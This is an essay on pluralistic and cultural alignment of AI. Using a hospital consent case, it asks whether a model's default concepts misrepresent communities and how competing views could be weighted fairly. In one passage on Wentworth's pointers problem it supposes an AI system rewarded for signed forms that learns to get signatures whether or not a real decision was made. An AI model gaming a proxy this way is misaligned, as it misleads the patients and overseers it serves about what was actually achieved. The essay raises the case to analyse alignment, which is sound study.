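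Tiny Aya's regional versions are a compromise that requires fewer resources. Its developers further trained copies of the base model on groups of regions, then merged each copy with the global version. This improved translation by up to 5.5 points in South Asia and by an average of 1.7 in Africa, on a 100-point scale of character overlap with a reference translation. But the South Asian group covers only nine languages with limited data, so English made up a larger share of its training mixture than in the other groups.

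Small communities may gain little even from a good regional model. A model trained on standard Thai, for example, could give speakers of northern dialects the standard Thai categories. Communities too small or too poor to build a model are left out altogether. Chae and colleagues say their study underrepresents the Global South for related reasons, including limited data and computing power.

### Pluralistic alignment

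Pluralistic alignment changes how a model responds when people disagree, whereas the methods above change what it has learned or how it represents that knowledge. According to *Whose Alignment?* (2026), Sorensen and colleagues (2024) distinguished three forms of it. Suppose the model is advising the woman deciding whether to take a job far from her ageing parents. Under Overton pluralism, it presents the range of reasonable answers: take the job, decide with the family, or stay nearby. Under steerable pluralism, it answers from a perspective that she or the developer specifies. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as people in some population would, so if 60% of them favour the job, it recommends the job in about 60% of its replies.

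Each form needs its own test. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose two measures for Overton pluralism:

coverage = supported views the model gives / all views people support

validity = supported views the model gives / all views the model gives

If people hold four views and a model lists five, three of which people actually hold, the model's coverage is 75% (three of four) and its validity is 60% (three of five). Listing more views can raise coverage, but any invented views lower validity.

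For steerable pluralism, they compare the model's distance from a group's real answers before and after it receives the instruction to answer as that group:

improvement = distance before − distance after

Telling GPT-4o to answer as a Jordanian moved its answers 3.74 units closer to Jordan's position on Tao and colleagues' cultural map, but telling it to answer as a Finn moved them 2.23 units farther from Finland's.

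A model can achieve distributional pluralism across a whole population and still misrepresent the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' answers still matches the overall figure of 50%. Even correct shares may not help the person asking. If a minority makes up a tenth of the population, a member who asks once has a one-in-ten chance of getting the answer typical of the minority, unless the model can tell who is asking.

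Researchers have tried to build such systems, but mostly for large populations. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 studies that specified both a form of pluralism and a real group of people to compare the model with. None tested Overton pluralism separately by country or subgroup. The Modular Pluralism system combines the outputs of models trained to represent particular communities. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that this assumes each model represents its community well, which is hard to test. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give several perspectives. This is simpler to run, but the model can still only learn to present perspectives that are in its training data.

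*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names cultural alignment as a popular use of steerable pluralism. Steerable pluralism needs no retraining if a prompt is enough, so it takes the fewest resources of the methods here. But a model trained on little text by members of a community may produce a stereotype when prompted with the community's name, and a developer can't check the output without asking the community's members.

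Surveys of small communities are also imprecise. If one person in ten holds a view, there is a 12% chance that a random sample of 20 people will include nobody who holds it. The developer would then set that view's share to zero, and giving the community more weight afterwards would not restore it.

Pluralistic alignment also relies on the concepts the model already has. Suppose a Korean man asks what he owes his *hyeong* (older brother), and the model has merged the concepts of older and younger brother. It could offer him several well-supported views about duties between brothers without addressing the duties he has because his brother is older.

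## Whether a majority or averaged concept system misrepresents communities

A Korean man who asks about his older brother and gets advice about brothers in general has received an answer to a slightly different question. The worry that this happens to some communities more than others rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. People's values are about the world as their own concepts divide it.
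2. A model's default concepts are closer to some communities' concepts than to others'.
3. A model interprets goals and instructions using its default concepts.
4. Therefore, people whose concepts are further from the defaults more often get something other than what they meant.

The conclusion also holds only if the concepts differ enough to change what the model does. Disagreement about who can refuse medical treatment could hurt someone, but disagreement about the line between "cup" and "mug" rarely does.

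Suppose an elderly woman has advanced cancer, and her hospital has told the AI system that handles its paperwork to follow "the patient's own decision". According to *Family roles in informed consent from the perspective of young Chinese doctors*, Western doctors inform the patient and respect her choice. They don't tell her relatives about her condition without her consent, except in special circumstances, such as when she can no longer decide. Chinese doctors customarily inform both the patient and her family, and sometimes tell the family first. Relatives who think the truth would seriously harm her may ask the doctors to hide it. The table shows, in simplified form, what could count as her own decision under each practice.

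| What happens | Consent is individual | Consent belongs to the family |
|---|---|---|
| She hears the diagnosis and chooses alone | Her own decision | Not settled until her family agrees |
| She asks her son to decide | Her own decision, because she chose to delegate it | A normal way for her to decide |
| Her children decide before anyone tells her | Not her decision | Can count as a decision made for her, as one of the family |

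This may be a difference in values rather than concepts. *Translation of bioethics across cultural borders* quotes a nurse in mainland China recalling an old man who always wanted to go home to die, but whose family refused. The nurse distinguished the man's wish from the family's decision. On that reading, Chinese and Western clinicians share the concept of a patient's own wish and disagree about how much it should count. But *How Does Confucianism Influence Health Behaviors, Health Outcomes and Medical Decisions?* describes the Confucian value of familism, according to which nobody can live a good life alone. Someone who thinks this way might not regard a choice made without the family as fully the patient's own. The case probably involves differences in both values and concepts.

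### Values and the concepts that express them

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* gives the best support for the claim that people's values depend on their own concepts. He models a person as an agent with a utility function *u*(X), where X are the variables in that person's own model of the world. The person observes very few of these directly. Most are latent variables, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which the person has to infer from observations such as the light reaching their eyes. People mostly care about latent variables, and they care about how things actually are. For example, someone who wants a stranger to be happy would not be satisfied with a false belief that the stranger is happy.

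In the hospital, the signature on a consent form is observable, but the decision behind it is latent. If developers reward an AI system for signed forms, it could become very good at getting signatures, whether or not anyone has made a decision. To do better, it would have to find whatever in its own model corresponds to the woman's decision. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, the problem of determining which variables in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. If the system's model includes individual choices but nothing like a decision that a family reaches together, it could easily pick the wrong variable.

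For some concepts, the problem has no solution. Wentworth's example is a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. "Tree" is much easier, because trees are a recurring pattern that helps anyone make predictions, and he thinks even an alien could recognise it. A family's decision is probably more like a tree than a ghost, because it leaves evidence, such as who comes to the meeting, whom the doctor telephones and who signs. A model could learn this pattern from enough text by people who decide this way.

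Finding the right variable may still not be enough. Wentworth points out that an AI system that relies on a person's model of the world may make bad predictions, while one that relies on its own may not represent what the person values. Suppose the woman's children want to protect her by withholding a diagnosis they believe would crush her. If the system adopts their view, it acts on a prediction about her reaction that could be false. If it uses only its own categories, it may classify what they call protection as deception.

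Wentworth's post is about one person and one machine. It extends to communities only if people in different communities have different latent variables, and in many cases they may not. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) observes that most people accept certain core elements of well-being, with some variation between times and places. Common accounts include health, security, food, shelter and social relationships. A system that relieved the woman's pain and arranged for her children to visit would serve her well under either practice, without settling what "the patient's own decision" means. Many everyday requests are like this, so a common core of concepts could be enough for most of what people ask of a model.

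A majority or averaged concept system seems least likely to be enough where people disagree about what is at stake. *Who defines good and bad?* notes that even a cancer patient's "best interest" is hard to define. Patients may hope for a better quality of life and a dignified death, while their children may insist on treatment out of filial piety, the duty children owe their parents.

Agreement on words can also hide disagreement about concepts. Gabriel describes a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found they converge on five principles, including fairness and privacy. He asks whether these words are only placeholders. For example, two people can both want AI to be fair, but one may mean that its procedures should be unbiased while the other cares about who gains and loses from it.

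### Whose concepts are the default

The evidence that models lean towards some communities is stronger for values than for concepts. In survey comparisons, models' answers are usually closest to those of people in rich Western countries. On concepts, however, many models divide colours more simply than English speakers do, and models' use of "this" and "that" matched neither English nor Chinese speakers. A model's defaults could therefore differ from every community's concepts. A non-Western default would also misrepresent some people. For example, a system that assumed families make medical decisions would misunderstand a Danish patient who expected to make her own choice.

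An averaged default could be worse than a majority one because it may serve nobody, not even the majority. If a model blended individual and family consent, it might require both the woman and her family to agree to any change. If she asked to go home and her family refused, she would stay in hospital because the system would have no agreement to act on. She would go home under individual consent. Family consent would also keep her in hospital, but because her family had decided that she should stay.

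Some compromises are reasoned rather than arbitrary. *Patient Participation in Decision‐Making During Nursing Care* discusses relational autonomy, which takes into account a patient's family and social setting as well as her individual autonomy. Its supporters reached this position by argument and can use it to explain why her family should be present. It may also be close to what many patients want. *Can physicians' judgments of futility be accepted by patients?* reports that Japanese patients in a recent survey wanted their families involved in medical decisions.

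The bigger difficulty is that members of the same community disagree with each other. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, found that 36% of 57 papers on language technology and culture used nationality to stand for culture. Medical writing does the same. *Patient privacy and autonomy* contrasts a family-centred China with a West that values autonomy, and says that the family's consent replaces the patient's in Chinese medical practice.

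*Found in Translation* reports on a communication course for medical trainers in China. The trainers told the organisers that doctors there consider it appropriate to tell the family the news and let them decide how to handle the patient's needs. When the organisers asked what the trainers would want for themselves, 48 of 49 said they would want to hear the news directly. One added that this wouldn't happen, "because in China no one would approach me first."

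People who teach patient-centred communication are not a random sample of Chinese patients, but other people may also treat others differently from how they want to be treated themselves. In a 2008 survey of the Japanese public, people wanted life-prolonging treatment for family members more than for themselves. A woman could therefore favour one rule for her parents and another for herself. A model that learned "the Chinese concept of consent" from what children do for their parents would then apply the wrong rule to her when she fell ill.

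Collecting more statements about cultures might not help. Some systems search online discussions for facts of the form "in this group, people widely accept this belief". Zhou and colleagues argue that these systems mainly learn the stereotypes of whoever wrote the text, and miss what people do without commenting on it. For example, the claim that Midwesterners call fizzy drinks "pop" is itself American folklore about the Midwest. Some of a model's training text about Chinese families and consent probably comes from bioethicists who are contrasting China with the West and so have a reason to emphasise the difference.

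This objection refutes the version of the argument in which each nation has one concept system and the model has America's. A more careful version still holds, because anyone whose concepts are far from the model's defaults may be misunderstood, regardless of nationality. A separate default for each country would not solve this problem, because concepts also vary within countries. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers specify a particular application and audience. They suggest that for a healthcare chatbot, users' medical literacy may matter more than their nationality.

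### Asking a model to use another concept

If a model has learned a concept but doesn't use it by default, someone can prompt it to. The hospital could add a sentence to the system's instructions saying that a decision counts as the patient's own when she and her family have agreed on it. This would take almost no work and would help every family on the ward that makes decisions this way. It is probably the best practical reply to the argument, at least for institutions that know whom they serve.

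It works less well for individuals, because the work of clarifying falls mostly on people whose concepts are furthest from the default. Wentworth observes that people experience their latent variables as things in the world rather than as parts of a model. A woman who has always made big decisions with her family would not think to define "my own decision", and neither would an American. If the default is individual consent, the American can leave the phrase undefined without being misunderstood, while the woman has to discover that the model interprets it differently and then explain what she means.

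A model may also fail to apply a concept even when the prompt asks for it. One of the models that wrote birthday greetings in Hindi used the word for a father's mother even when the prompt specified a mother's mother. A model may also apply a caricature. In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Bard 14 questions about the nature of reality and of human beings. The chatbots offered alternatives to their original answers only when prompted. They named particular Western schools of thought, but often grouped non-Western ones under broad labels such as "African ontologies" and "Indigenous ontologies". Bard and GPT-4 did give some specific examples, such as Asase Yaa, the Akan people's Mother Earth.

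These chatbots are long out of date, and the researchers asked each one every question only once, so current models may well do better. But a hospital that used a vague instruction such as "follow Chinese customs" would still risk caricature. A model could take the instruction to mean that the patient's wishes don't matter, which few Chinese doctors would accept.

The system could instead ask the woman to say who should decide. The concept of individual consent can accommodate her answer even if she names her son, because handing him the decision would be her choice. But the question assumes that the decision is hers to hand over, so it isn't neutral. Asking it may also reveal that she is seriously ill, which her family wanted to avoid. Asking her son first would be biased toward his authority instead. A hospital could reduce the problem by asking every patient on admission, before there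 is any bad news, although that still gives the patient the first say.

### Errors, missing concepts and narrowed options

A model that misreads the woman's instruction could wrong her in different ways that call for different remedies. The simplest is to mistake what she wants. She meant "whatever my family and I agree on", but the system sends her a form to sign alone. She can correct this error if she notices it.

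She can't easily correct it if the system leaves her no way to say what she means. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's account of hermeneutical injustice, which happens when a society's shared concepts don't include the ones some people need to make their experiences understood. Their example is transgender people in societies with little understanding of gender variance. Others misinterpret their experiences, and they may have trouble getting healthcare, work or housing as a result. *Equity Bias* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems that lack the concepts to interpret marginalised people's experiences, and warns that people increasingly use such systems as search engines.

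Kay and colleagues use the term "generative hermeneutical ignorance" for cases in which a model misrepresents people because it lacks cultural understanding. Their example is a set of images from the image generator Midjourney in which a time traveller takes group selfies. Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors beam at the camera like modern Americans, and Aztec warriors smile beside Spanish conquistadors. The model evidently applied one culture's way of posing for photographs to everyone, though one set of pictures isn't enough to tell how common this mistake is.

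The woman's situation differs from Fricker's account, because her family and doctors already have the concept of a family decision and only the system lacks it. The harm grows if she can't get around the system. If the form has one signature line and the chatbot keeps asking what she personally wants, she could be unable to give her real answer. Kay and colleagues say that people can close such gaps through dialogue and education, whereas a model's gaps come from the limits of the technology. This contrast seems too strong, since a user can explain a concept to a chatbot, although her explanation won't necessarily help the next patient.

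Ignoring what someone says is a different wrong. A Chinese geriatrician described a 97-year-old man who had said he did not want intensive care or a breathing tube if his breathing failed again and he was unlikely to recover. When his condition worsened, his son insisted on doing everything possible. Doctors intubated the man twice and later performed a tracheotomy, and he died shortly afterwards. The geriatrician had understood his wishes, but the man lacked the authority to have them followed.

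A model could also make people less likely to think of some options, even if they can still say what they want. Haghighi and colleagues define ontological harm as the negative, often long-term impact of systems that limit what people consider possible or can think about. They asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree, asked again after saying they were from Iran, and then asked in Persian. The trees looked much alike, with symmetrical branches and no visible roots. A picture without roots leaves out the underground networks through which trees exchange nutrients with fungi and each other, even though the picture isn't wrong. Similarly, when chatbots were asked what a human is, their biological and philosophical definitions all started from a separate individual.

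Suppose a woman of any background asks a model to help her plan for the end of her life, and it writes a clear document in which every sentence begins "I want". She got what she asked for and could have asked for something else, but she may never have thought of calling a family meeting. This kind of harm can affect people whose concepts match the model's defaults, because they are the least likely to come across an alternative.

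Haghighi and colleagues argue for this effect but do not measure it, because they studied chatbots and not the people who use them. Models could also have the opposite effect. Kay and colleagues suggest that models could offer people new ways to interpret their experiences and help them express things they had no words for. A patient who knew only one way of making medical decisions could learn about another from a chatbot. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by asking people to list their options for a decision, with and without a model's help, and comparing the lists.

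### Criticising and sharing concepts

Some local concepts may deserve to be criticised. If the system treats the children's decision as the woman's own, it will help them keep her in hospital when she wants to go home. *Who defines good and bad?*, which is itself about Eastern culture, warns that family decision-making can infringe a patient's autonomy by absorbing her wishes into a collective will. Gabriel argues more generally that only a naive relativist would accept every society's conception of justice, so AI may need limits even on practices with wide local support. He also cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may come to want less. If the woman has deferred to others all her life, her willingness to let her son decide may be weak evidence of what she would have wanted otherwise.

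But a model can understand a concept without endorsing it. It needs the family's concept of a decision to notice that the woman disagrees with that concept, or to explain why her wish matters in terms her son would accept. This reply is more convincing when the model gives advice than when it acts. It can explain both views of consent to everyone, but when it books either a bed on the ward or an ambulance home, it has to act on one of them.

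Much of the criticism also comes from within the communities themselves. *Practical dilemmas and communication reconstruction of patients' right to informed consent* describes how Chinese law moved from giving families the main authority, to shared decisions, to a rule that puts the patient first. In practice, relatives still often decide, even for patients who are fully capable of deciding themselves. A model that learned its default from established practice would reproduce one side of a debate among Chinese people. A model that learned it from English text might give the same answer as the reformers, but not necessarily for reasons that would persuade a Chinese family.

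Individual consent deserves the same scrutiny, because it can leave a frightened person alone with a choice she would rather share. Kay and colleagues warn that hermeneutical injustice is a high risk when only dominant groups write the rules for aligning AI, and those groups are unlikely to see many faults in their own concepts.

Shared concepts are also useful. The woman's nurse, her surgeon and her relatives abroad all need to know what "consent" on a form means. If the system interpreted every instruction through the concepts of whoever gave it, two people could agree to the same sentence and expect different things to happen. Gabriel points out that decent people often conflict because their common-sense moralities differ. He also thinks advanced AI, like the internet, may be too global to divide neatly into local versions.

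People can cooperate under a shared definition for a particular purpose without giving up their own concepts. According to *Cultural sensitivity in brain death determination*, informed consent in modern Western medicine requires doctors to disclose the relevant information and a competent patient to decide voluntarily. Japanese regulators have adopted these principles, but Japanese physicians still have to give precedence to the family's consent. A common definition can therefore coordinate rules and paperwork while practice stays much the same, which may frustrate reformers.

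The need for a shared concept doesn't justify choosing the majority's. Whichever concept people choose, some will already have it and others will have to learn it, much as some people at an international meeting get to speak their native language. If the same communities always have to do the learning, they have a reasonable complaint, even when everyone benefits from sharing a concept.

### What weighting would be fair

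Suppose people who treat consent as individual wrote 85% of the relevant text but make up 45% of the world's population and 10% of the patients on the woman's ward. Individual consent would be the majority concept if we counted text, but family consent would be if we counted people or patients. These figures are invented, but they show that the majority concept depends on what we count.

Weighting communities by how much text they have online is practical because nobody has to decide the weights, and it helps a model predict what people write. But it is hard to defend as fair. The amount of text depends largely on a community's wealth, its internet access and how much its members like to post, none of which gives it a stronger claim to define consent for other people.

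Weighting each person equally is a much better starting point. But a community of 10,000 would have about 1/800,000 of the total weight, so it would be outweighed whenever its concept differed from those of larger groups. Equal weights also give billions of people who will never meet the woman a say in her treatment.

Giving more weight to the people most affected would avoid that. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, argues that fairness requires respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. The woman's claim is very strong, because it is her body and her death. Her children also have a claim, because they will care for her and grieve for her, while strangers have almost none. This seems the most attractive of the three schemes, but it doesn't settle the original dispute, because setting the weights already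 requires taking a side. A familist would say that her children's claim is much stronger than an individualist would allow.

Gabriel instead asks how people who disagree about morality could fairly choose principles for AI. He starts from the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reasonable pluralism, that reasonable people will continue to hold different beliefs about what is valuable. Even someone who had discovered the true morality probably couldn't convince everyone else with evidence and reason, so building it into powerful AI would mean imposing it on them. Gabriel considers three ways to avoid this.

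One approach is to look for principles that people already accept for different reasons, as many do with human rights. Most people agree that individuals deserve some protection from violence and bodily interference. That principle might justify letting the woman refuse a breathing tube, whether her family thinks of her body as sacred or as her own property, but it wouldn't determine who should hear the diagnosis first. Gabriel notes that rights against interference have wide support but leave many questions open, while rights to positive help give more guidance but have less support.

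Another approach is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. They might also insist that it help the worst-off most. In a separate essay on justice, Gabriel argues that the effects of AI systems on the worst-off need particular attention in some settings. People who didn't know whether they would be the patient or her son might well let every adult choose, while still healthy, who should make decisions for them later. That rule leans towards individual consent, but someone raised in a family-centred tradition could accept it and name the whole family.

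The last approach uses voting or other methods to combine people's views. Gabriel points to impossibility theorems, beginning with the work of Condorcet and Kenneth Arrow, which show that no rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent group ranking can meet even some very mild conditions. Adding up preferences also counts malicious ones and ignores how benefits are distributed. In a more democratic version, people would discuss and vote on general rules for AI instead of having a system continually total their preferences.

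Gabriel and Keeling's *A Matter of Principle?* (2025) argues that AI should follow principles that come out of fair processes, and that these principles can vary with the context. A hospital could therefore have a different rule from a bank, and perhaps from a hospital elsewhere. The paper argues that following people's intentions isn't enough, and neither is being helpful, honest and harmless, because neither standard gives adequate guidance when several parties are involved. The woman's hospital has this problem, since the system could be helpful to her or to her son.

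A fair process can still hide disagreement if people understand the words in its questions differently. If a ballot asked whether AI should respect the patient's own decision, people who think consent is individual and people who think it belongs to the family could both vote yes, and the result would look like agreement. The organisers would learn more by describing the woman, her son and the unsigned form, and asking what the system should do next.
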